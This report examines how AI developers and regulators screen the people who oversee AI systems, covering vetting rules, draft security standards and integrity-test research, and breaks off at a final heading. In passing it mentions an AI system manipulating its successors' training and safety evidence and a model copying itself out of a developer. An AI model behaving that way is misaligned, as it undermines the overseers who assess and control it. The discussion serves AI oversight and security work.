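# Screening people for trustworthiness before they oversee AI systems

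## Who oversees AI systems and what screening them means

Screening for trustworthiness means trying to judge, before someone starts a job, whether they will behave honestly in it. Employers do this with background checks, interviews, references and written tests. Two kinds of written test have been studied extensively. Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict dishonest or harmful conduct at work. Situational judgment tests describe a dilemma at work and ask the candidate to choose or rate possible responses. Police forces, nuclear plants and intelligence agencies have used some form of screening for decades.

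Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on particular people to test a model, decide whether it is safe to release, monitor its behavior and guard the files that contain it. Some work for the developer, others for outside bodies or the state. An oversight post is any job whose holder can approve, stop, inspect or correct an AI system, or can access the controls used to do so.

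### The posts and the harm each could do

Release decisions matter most. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A dishonest member of the advisory group can slant its advice, and a dishonest executive can overrule honest advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the severe harms at stake to include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes a holistic judgment of all the evidence, including test results, so a decision made in bad faith is hard to tell from an honest mistake.

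Safety evaluators supply much of that evidence. They try to find out what a model can do when someone works to draw out its capabilities, and the result depends on how much effort they make. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who stops early or leaves out one bad run can therefore report a reassuring result without stating anything false.

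Other staff review alerts about AI models, which now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to code and company systems. Monitoring software flags conduct that looks wrong, and the reviewers decide which flags matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company behind the Claude models, raises the possibility that an AI system used inside a developer might manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to assess their safety. A wrongly closed alert could let this kind of conduct through.

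Other people have access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access and requires more than one person's approval. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with maximal access would gain no significant help towards catastrophic harm. The controls it envisages would also apply to the chief executive. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry that it cannot commit to alone.

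Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. An assessor with narrow access can steal little but also discover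 little. A bad embedded evaluator is probably more likely to do harm through a clean report on a model that nobody examined closely than through theft, because the public trusts an outsider's word more than the company's own.

Inspectors and other officials check whether developers comply with laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. An inspector can accept a misleading incident report without question, or sell the secrets in it.

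### Four ways an overseer can fail

Personnel security, the work of protecting organisations from the people they trust, mostly focuses on theft or sabotage, whether for money or for a foreign state. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They judge that the insiders who could do the most damage are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power. Character matters, though perhaps less than one would guess. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate other people) are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour.

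An overseer who would never steal might still conceal or soften a finding. When the launch date is fixed and the boss wants good news, "we could not rule this out" can become "we found no evidence of this". Character matters, since a braver person would resist, but incentives matter more, and they can come from the contract as well as the person. METR (2026) prefaced its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions, although Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions. Neither disclosure is evidence that anyone softened a finding, but such terms could put pressure on evaluators, and no test of an evaluator's honesty would remove that pressure.

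Careless approval can do as much damage as sabotage. A reviewer may have four hundred alerts to check in one afternoon, or a manager may sign off on a statistical argument without following it. These failures come from workload and lack of skill, and the remedies are more staff, more time and better training. Some people are also more careful than others by temperament, so a personality test could help a little.

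An overseer may be trustworthy when appointed and later give way to a debt, a grievance, a threat to a relative or a patient approach from an intelligence service. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases are a skewed sample because the best-hidden infiltrators are never discovered. Even so, the pattern is a problem for any test that a candidate takes only once. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the same objection to background checks, whose results hold only up to the date of the check.

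Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. Integrity tests and situational judgment tests come before. They have the best chance of screening out would-be thieves and some chance of screening out people who would soften findings. They can do nothing about overwork, and the most they can do about later recruitment is identify people who would be easier to recruit.

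### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much management research on trust starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Under this definition, a clerk who behaves well only because a camera is running is cooperating, but the employer need not trust the clerk. Similarly, a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights reduces the need to trust either of them.

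Mayer and colleagues proposed that three qualities make a person trustworthy in the truster's eyes. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, and it is specific to that domain. An engineer who is excellent at finding flaws in a model may be bad at telling an executive to delay it. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit, as a mentor wishes a protégé well. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three qualities can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree, so judging someone "trustworthy" always involves choosing a threshold. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most at the beginning of a relationship, when the truster has had little chance to observe benevolence but can ask third parties about past conduct, as when an employer is choosing among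 strangers.

If integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts, whether an overseer has it depends on who the truster is. A developer might value discretion and loyalty to the firm, while the public, which bears much of the risk, would want an evaluator who reports a danger even when the firm would prefer silence. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how far these expectations can differ. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff for mishandling sensitive information and breaking trust. One of them, the technical contact for METR's audit of a security incident, said OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. The public record does not settle who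 was right, but a company could record as a breach of trust in a personnel file what an outsider might regard as doing the job properly.

Who picks the overseers also reflects whose trust they are expected to earn. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Since April 2026, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. A developer has a fair claim to confidentiality, since a leak of weights or attack methods would harm the public as well as the company. But overseers are there partly to restrain the developer, so its approval alone cannot establish their integrity. Screening tests are least controversial when they target theft, sabotage and falsified results, which both the employer and the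 public would condemn.

The three-part account is of limited use for selection because it explains why people come to trust someone, and a good fraudster also seems able, kind and principled. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled 132 independent samples and found that ability, benevolence and integrity helped to explain risk-taking and job performance, including harmful behaviour at work, even after allowing for trust itself. But the study measured the behaviour of the people doing the trusting. Finding out whether a candidate who looks honest will later act honestly takes a different kind of study.

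### How researchers validate a selection test

The procedure is simple to describe. Researchers give the test to a group of candidates and record the scores. They wait, often for a year or more. Then they measure the criterion, the later outcome that the test is meant to predict, such as recorded misconduct, and correlate it with the scores. To do this they convert each person's test score and criterion score into standard scores (*z*), which give the distance from the group's average in standard deviations, multiply the two together, and average the products over all *n* people:

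*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*(test) × *z*(criterion)

The result is the validity coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means the scores have no linear relationship with later conduct, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If a high score indicates honesty and the criterion counts offences, a working test produces a negative coefficient, and researchers usually flip the sign for convenience.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a validity of 0.3. Their test scores and later conduct both follow a bell curve, and each measure divides them into a top half and a bottom half.

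| | Later conduct in the better half | Later conduct in the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| 500 high scorers | 298 | 202 |
| 500 low scorers | 202 | 298 |

A useless test would put 250 people in every cell. With this one, an employer who takes only high scorers raises the share of better-behaved recruits from 50% to about 60%. That is worth having for a firm that hires thousands. As a verdict on one person it is weak: two in five of the high scorers end up in the worse half, and two in five of the low scorers, whom the employer would have turned away, end up in the better one. The test does somewhat better at the bad end. Of the 100 people with the worst conduct, about 71 would be low scorers and 29 high scorers. (When the conduct is as rare as espionage, the arithmetic becomes much less kind.)

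A screening test's validity coefficient depends on the criterion, the measure of conduct that test scores are compared with. A good criterion is hard to find for oversight posts because insiders hide their misconduct. If an evaluator quietly softened a finding and nobody noticed, it would be recorded as good conduct, and the coefficient would then measure how well the test predicts getting caught.

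It also matters whom the researchers test. In a predictive study, they test applicants and follow those who get the job, ideally without anyone using the scores in hiring. This resembles real selection because the applicants want the post and have good reason to flatter themselves, but it is slow, and people leave before the follow-up. In a concurrent study, researchers test current staff once and compare the scores with existing conduct records. This takes weeks, but the staff have already passed hiring, which narrows the range of scores and tends to shrink the correlation. They may also have less to gain by faking, and the employer may already have dismissed the people with the worst conduct. Being disciplined may also change how an employee answers questions about honesty, in which case the conduct has affected the score.

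A single developer would struggle to run either kind of study on its own overseers. In a sample of 40 people, an observed validity of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.56. Developers will have to take most of their evidence from shops, banks, police forces and other workplaces where researchers have tested thousands of people.

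## What AI developers and regulators now require

Current rules and draft standards relevant to oversight jobs deal mostly with background checks, access control and technical skill. The closest they come to a test of honesty is a European code of practice's mention of "personnel integrity testing", which may mean something else.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In July 2025, a Code of Practice written by independent experts came out to help companies meet those duties. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can follow the Code to show that they obey the Act, which involves less paperwork and gives more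 legal certainty than other routes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and may show that they do by other appropriate means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. A signatory that skipped the Code's personnel measures would not automatically break the law, but it would have to explain why it skipped them.

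*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers staff screening in an appendix on security. Signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access. They also limit how many people can access the weights directly, review who has authorisation at least every six months, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The appendix counts AI models as possible insiders too, so it includes barriers to stop a model copying itself out. The appendix does not specify what a background check should cover, who should judge the result or how often to repeat the check.

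A separate list deals with assurance, meaning evidence that the security measures work. It includes the "validation of insider threat security mitigations" through "periodic personnel integrity testing". Neither the appendix nor a summary of the Code by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains what "integrity testing" means. A psychologist would probably take it to mean a questionnaire that staff fill in every year or two. A police officer would think of a covert test, in which someone offers an engineer money for a restricted file to see what she does. A security manager might think of a drill, with a staged approach to several employees and a count of how many report it.

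The neighbouring items on the list suggest that "integrity testing" means a covert test or a drill. They include outside security reviews, red-teaming (staged attacks by friendly experts) and rewards for people who find software bugs, all of which test whether a safeguard holds. The stated objective is also to validate the company's measures, and a questionnaire about attitudes to theft would reveal little about whether the background checks or the training work. But "personnel integrity" is a natural name for a quality of people, which fits a questionnaire, and questionnaires are cheap and easy to buy. A company that bought a questionnaire and a company that hired actors to bribe its engineers could both tell the Commission in good faith that they do integrity testing, though only the second would have learned much about its defences.

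The background checks apply to people with access to model weights. For people who evaluate models, Samwald and colleagues instead list qualifications: a PhD or equivalent research experience, having published their own evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Outside evaluators need expertise, sound information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. None of these requirements addresses whether an evaluator is willing to report an unwelcome result. If a company searches early for a qualified outside evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, it may proceed without one but must account for the extra uncertainty.

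The Code does more about evaluators' working conditions. Evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. These provisions help prevent softened findings and careless approvals, because even an honest evaluator cannot do a thorough job with three days and a weak version of the model.

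### Competence, training and authority

The AI Act itself has rules about the people who oversee AI systems, but they are aimed at a different sort of overseer, such as a bank employee who reviews automated credit decisions or a recruiter whose software ranks applicants. Under Article 14, companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets requirements about character. These duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

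Frontier developers could still learn from the three qualities of competence, training and authority, although an overseer who has all three can still take a bribe. Competence and training make careless approval less likely. Authority addresses a failure that no screening test can prevent, in which an honest overseer sees the danger but has no power to stop the system.

### Help with vetting from the US government

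The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers AI developers US government help with vetting. The directive, issued in June, is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use faster. In it, the president gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The law firm Crowell & Moring classes the effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not specify a vetting method or list the posts that need vetting.

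A government can check a candidate's name against intelligence files that no employer may see, so its help would be most useful for detecting recruits of a foreign state. It would be much less useful against an evaluator who softens a finding, and it could make her position harder. In the same memorandum, the president commits the government to bringing the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". An agency that wants to use a model quickly would then help vet the people who might advise against releasing it.

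*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked ways to protect AI systems. Personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was among the priorities, but not among the ten that participants considered most important. Those ten included a national strategy to deter theft by foreign states, secure sharing of incident reports and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights.

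### Five levels of sensitivity

The most detailed scheme, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March and is still a draft. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels of security for AI model weights that RAND, an American research institute, described in 2024. A developer at this level could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Present practice falls short of that level, according to the web page of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the standard (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though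 they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Under the draft, an employer gives every post a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews the level every year. Obligations accumulate from level to level. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US security clearance questionnaire. At levels 4 and 5, the employer also interviews the candidate and people who know them about the candidate's character and reliability. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive post or monitoring raises a concern.

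| Sensitivity level | Vetting | What the holder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form and interviews | Also giving notice of travel, and approval by two people for critical operations |
| 5 | Disclosure form and interviews | Also special rules for those who look after weights, and restrictions after leaving |

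Regular rescreening partly answers the objection that a background check covers only what happened before it. At level 5, a debt that begins the month after a check would go unnoticed for about a year, or less if monitoring picked it up, whereas a check at hiring alone would never find it. Of the scheme's parts, the interviews come closest to judging character. How well they do so depends largely on what the interviewer asks and how she scores the answers, and the draft leaves the criteria for judging candidates to a separate framework document.

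Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer can vet people well enough for this level of threat, because it can use only the private sources that the law lets it consult. The draft's first open question is whether such vetting can ever be enough without government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The draft therefore relies heavily on rules that still work when an untrustworthy person passes the screening. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models. In the most secure areas, two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone below level 5 needs an escort.

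Grading posts by access makes sense against theft, but it suits some oversight posts badly. A member of a safety advisory group might never handle the weights, and the evaluator whose report the group relies on might not either. The draft might therefore give both a fairly low level, though together they could cause a dangerous model to be released to the public. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends its approach from weights to research secrets, again with five levels and heavier personnel measures towards the top. Its main defence is to give each person only the knowledge they need. This can hinder oversight, since someone who sees only one part of a project may be unable to judge whether the whole is safe.

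### Grading by possible harm

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the legal and policy website Just Security, makes a simpler proposal that suits evaluators better. It concerns foreign staff at American developers, because US export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export to their country. Companies in other industries have long managed this risk with written plans specifying who may see what. The article proposes that AI developers do the same and match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause.

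Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who run evaluations for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks, would undergo a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, continuing relationships, business ties and other conduct that suggests they might pass technology on. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. For them, a developer could adapt the US government's guidelines for security clearances, which weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

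The article proposes extra scrutiny for evaluators, even if they cannot copy the weights, and for people who could switch off a safeguard. But the vetting checks for foreign ties and money trouble, so an evaluator with no debts and no relatives abroad would pass easily, even though she might leave a bad test run out of a report to please her manager. The article supports its proposal with decades of practice in export control, which is weaker evidence than a study that follows vetted people and records what they do.

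Just Security also suggests that officials could provide the help offered in the presidential memorandum by keeping any sensitive intelligence about a candidate to themselves and giving the developer only a recommendation about access. This could ease a conflict with California privacy law, which gives candidates rights over some kinds of background report. But the developer would be acting on advice without being able to examine the reasons for it, and anyone outside the government would find it hard to notice a mistaken recommendation.

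### A recorder in the conference room

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the Justice Department's account. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. On October 9 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, though he wasn't authorised to enter it, that he had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and that a bag he left in another room contained a similar recorder. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI said an employee had planted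 the device, according to *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (Gold, 2026).

The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. If the allegations are true, he had passed whatever checks the company made at hiring, and it caught him about 14 months later because someone looked behind a television. A better check might have stopped him if he joined in order to spy, but not if he decided to spy only after he was hired, as most known insiders do. His case also exposes a weakness in grading checks by access, because he had no permission to use the room. A company that vets people according to the areas they are allowed to enter may vet lightly someone who goes into other areas without permission.

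*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised concerns about security inside OpenAI even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can access sensitive information. Such controls would help whether or not interviews can identify spies.

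### Hiring people to watch insiders

OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily on investigators. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites figures from Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment data. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-risk jobs in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from 9. These numbers are small enough that a few more or fewer job advertisements would change the growth rate, but they rose at both companies.

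The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000 a year. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, for $230,400 to $500,000 a year plus shares. The investigator combines evidence from access logs, digital forensics and interviews, uses tools including software that flags employees whose behaviour suddenly changes, and works with the personnel, legal and computing departments. Anthropic has one role tracking hostile groups outside the company and another, in internal risk, that includes sensitive interviews with staff.

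Huxiu reports that some security officers want to go further by checking candidates' finances and social lives and even giving them lie-detector tests, but that security teams have no veto and find it hard to restrain executives. This is a serious gap for oversight posts, because an executive who can overrule a safety recommendation can do more damage than most of the engineers the investigators watch.

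Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It has recruited from the US intelligence community for its internal-risk roles, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic warned investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on employees. An integrity test would be a poor defence against an impostor, who can give whatever answers score well. Checking applicants against their passports at interview is cheaper and works better. Pressure on existing staff calls for monitoring and a safe way to report threats.

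Investigators who protect company secrets can also end up investigating the people who oversee AI systems. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports one example.

### Terms for outside evaluators

Both companies have focused on what outside evaluators may see and publish. OpenAI previously kept a good deal of control over outside reviews. After a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of their review. The researchers had a few days in its offices and could examine roughly the week of the breach. That scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards, so even honest reviewers who made no mistakes could have missed what happened the following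 week.

The agreements of late 2026 are better. Under the terms Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators*, it cannot veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four embedded assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Whether such terms are fair depends on who decides what is confidential. A developer that can redact details of an attack method could also redact something merely embarrassing if it interprets "confidential" broadly. Transluce's right to disclose the effect of such restrictions is a useful check on this.

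Contract terms do little about friendship. METR's staff and the developers' safety staff work in a small field, so an assessor may find that she is checking the work of a former colleague, a friend or a possible future employer. AI security is a small field too. Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo of Irregular, a company that tests models for frontier developers, helped write *AI Security Priorities*, and the SL5 drafters thank both of them alongside security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. People will tell a friend about a problem that they would hide from an inspector, but friendship also makes a harsh finding more painful to write. An assessor could score very well on a test of honesty and still hesitate to write one, so it would be more useful to ask her whom she knows at the company and assign her friends' work to someone else.

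## Integrity tests and how well they predict misconduct

In the 1960s and 1970s, people in the lie-detector business developed integrity tests, which were questionnaires to help employers avoid hiring thieves. Test publishers later extended them to cover lateness, absence, drug use, violence and other counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate conduct that harms an employer or colleagues. By about 1990, American employers were using more than 40 such tests.

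### What the tests ask

Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the psychologist Paul Sackett lists their topics: how common the candidate thinks theft is, how severely employers should punish it, how often the candidate thinks about stealing, how easy stealing looks, which excuses for it sound reasonable, and how honest the candidate claims to be. Some tests also ask candidates to admit past wrongdoing. The items below are invented but typical.

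| Topic | Item | Answer that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| How common theft is | "Most people who handle cash keep some of it sooner or later." | Agree |
| Punishment | "A manager should dismiss anyone who takes stock home, even once." | Disagree |
| Excuses | "A company that underpays its staff can't complain when things go missing." | Agree |
| Temptation | "I have worked out how someone could steal from a place where I worked." | Agree |
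| Admissions | "In the past three years I have taken goods worth over $20 from an employer." | Agree |

In a simple version, candidates rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the scale for statements where agreement is a bad sign, adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. With these five items, total scores range from 5 for the most tolerant candidate to 25 for the strictest.

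Overt items are based on the idea that people who steal tend to think theft is common and excusable. A cashier who takes $10 a week knows from her own case that cashiers steal, may have friends who do the same, and has had to find a reason why it is all right. If asked what share of cashiers steal, she might sincerely answer "half", while an honest colleague answers "one in twenty". An overt test can therefore identify some people who would never admit to a theft, although it works less well on those who guess its purpose and fake their answers.

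The inference is less reliable for people who know a lot about dishonesty for innocent reasons. A fraud auditor may think theft is common because she has seen the figures. A security engineer at an AI developer has to imagine how someone could steal the model weights, so if she answered truthfully, she would agree that she has worked out how to steal from her employer.

Personality-based tests hide their purpose. Their questions about habits and feelings are used to predict how a person will behave at work. The Employment Inventory, for example, covers trouble with authority, thrill-seeking, hostility, an unhappy home life and lack of motivation. Some invented items in this style are "Teachers often sent me out of class", "I get restless when nothing risky is going on" and "I check my work even when nobody will look at it". None of these mentions theft, so the candidate has less idea what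 the employer is worried about.

Sackett describes a third type, the conditional reasoning test, which looks like a logic quiz. In one item, candidates read that American cars have become more reliable and choose an explanation, either that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars or that they used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. A candidate who keeps choosing explanations that assume bad intent may tend to see hostility in others and feel justified in retaliating. Early results for the version that measures aggression did not hold up well. The first researchers estimated its validity at 0.44. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression*, with more than twice as many people, put the comparable figure for counterproductive behaviour at 0.16, and at 0.10 for the version on sale.

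Sackett justifies using integrity tests by their effect on groups, since a workforce chosen with the test should misbehave less than one chosen without it. A safety advisory group with six seats is too small for a developer to expect the test's errors to average out.

### Which traits the scores reflect

Most personality researchers describe people by five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Integrity scores correlate with three of them: conscientiousness (being careful, dependable and organised), agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate) and emotional stability. Integrity scores predict misconduct somewhat better than those three traits do, which Sackett attributes to self-control. Integrity tests put more weight on self-control than ordinary measures of conscientiousness, which emphasise perseverance and ambition.

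Psychologists still disagree about which traits integrity tests measure. Some think the tests simply measure conscientiousness, while others point to honesty-humility, a sixth trait that the Big Five leaves out. In *Mapping Integrity in the Domain of Trait Personality*, Laginess (2016) compared these accounts by giving 436 psychology students two integrity tests, two personality questionnaires and a survey of their own misconduct at work. The best-supported accounts were conscientiousness alone, or conscientiousness combined with agreeableness and emotional stability. This evidence is modest because the traits overlapped so much that they caused problems in some of the statistical models, and all the measures were self-reported.

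These traits have both advantages and drawbacks in an oversight post. Careful people with good self-control are less likely to close an alert without reading it, but a spy who patiently copies files for a year also needs plenty of self-control. Agreeableness might even be a handicap in an evaluator, since a considerate person may find it harder to tell a friendly product team that its launch has to wait.

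### The 1993 estimate

For many years the best-known evidence came from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 validity coefficients covering 576,460 data points and estimated the validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance at 0.41. They had given the details in a longer report for the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992).

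The figure of 0.41 comes from only 23 of the coefficients in the collection, covering 6,674 people, all from studies that tested job applicants and later asked supervisors to rate their work. This was a sensible choice of studies, but the supervisors rated overall job performance, and a dishonest employee can be quick, charming and good with customers. The estimates for misconduct itself, also from studies that tested applicants and followed them, were lower.

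| Later outcome | Type of test | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings of performance | Both | 0.41 |
| Broad misconduct, from records and other outside measures | Overt | 0.39 |
| Broad misconduct, from records and other outside measures | Personality-based | 0.29 |
| Detected theft | Overt | 0.13 |

Overt tests were originally developed with theft in mind, but theft was the outcome they predicted worst. One reason could be that shops catch few thieves, so the records are poor. But Ones and colleagues calculated that even if theft records were very unreliable, the estimate would rise only to about 0.20. They concluded that the tests measure a general tendency to break rules, probably low conscientiousness, and that stealing is one expression of it.

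Other results in the report are reason for caution. When current employees took an overt test and reported their own misconduct at the same sitting, the corrected correlation was 0.99. No questionnaire predicts conduct that well, and two sets of answers from one person on one occasion will agree for many reasons, including how frank that person felt that day. Among applicants, who had more to lose by confessing, the correlation was 0.46.

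Overt tests predicted later misconduct at 0.39 when applicants took them but at only 0.09 when existing employees did. Ones and colleagues had no ready explanation for this gap, which matters to any developer that would promote its own engineers into oversight posts.

The data came largely from people with a commercial interest in the tests. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers and developers of every test they could find, and calculated 126 of the coefficients from the material they received. They found almost no difference between the results of published and unpublished studies. This suggests that the findings were not much distorted by journals, which sometimes print only successes, but the check could not include disappointing studies that publishers did not send.

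### A stricter selection of studies

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) tried to address that worry in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests, that examined scales specific to integrity, and that measured the work behaviour of individuals. This left 104 studies with 134 separate samples. Test publishers wrote about half of the studies. The corrected figures below allow for unreliable measures of the outcome.

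| Later outcome | Observed validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Performance in training | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Leaving the job | 0.07 | 0.09 |

For job performance, the estimate had fallen from 0.41 to 0.15. For counterproductive behaviour it was 0.32, close to the earlier findings, but it varied with who reported the behaviour. The validity was 0.42 against employees' own reports, 0.15 against employers' records, and 0.11 against other people's reports. If an employer hired only the top half of scorers, about 64% of them would be in the better-behaved half of all candidates at a validity of 0.42, and about 55% at 0.15. Hiring at random would give 50%.

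Which of these figures is most accurate depends on how accurate self-reports are. Employees know about thefts that nobody detected, so their own accounts could be the better measure. Ones and colleagues cite some support for this from research on young offenders, in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behaviour. But people's answering habits affect both the integrity test and the misconduct survey. A frank employee who admits to a minor theft will do badly on both, while a thief who denies everything will do well on both. Both employees raise the correlation even though the test has misjudged them. Since the people a developer most needs to exclude are skilled liars, the figures based on records and reports from other people seem a safer guide, even though records miss a great deal.

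The results also depended on who wrote the study. For job performance, the corrected validity was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Test publishers still contribute to this research. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, three of whom work for Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells personality tests.

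### The replies

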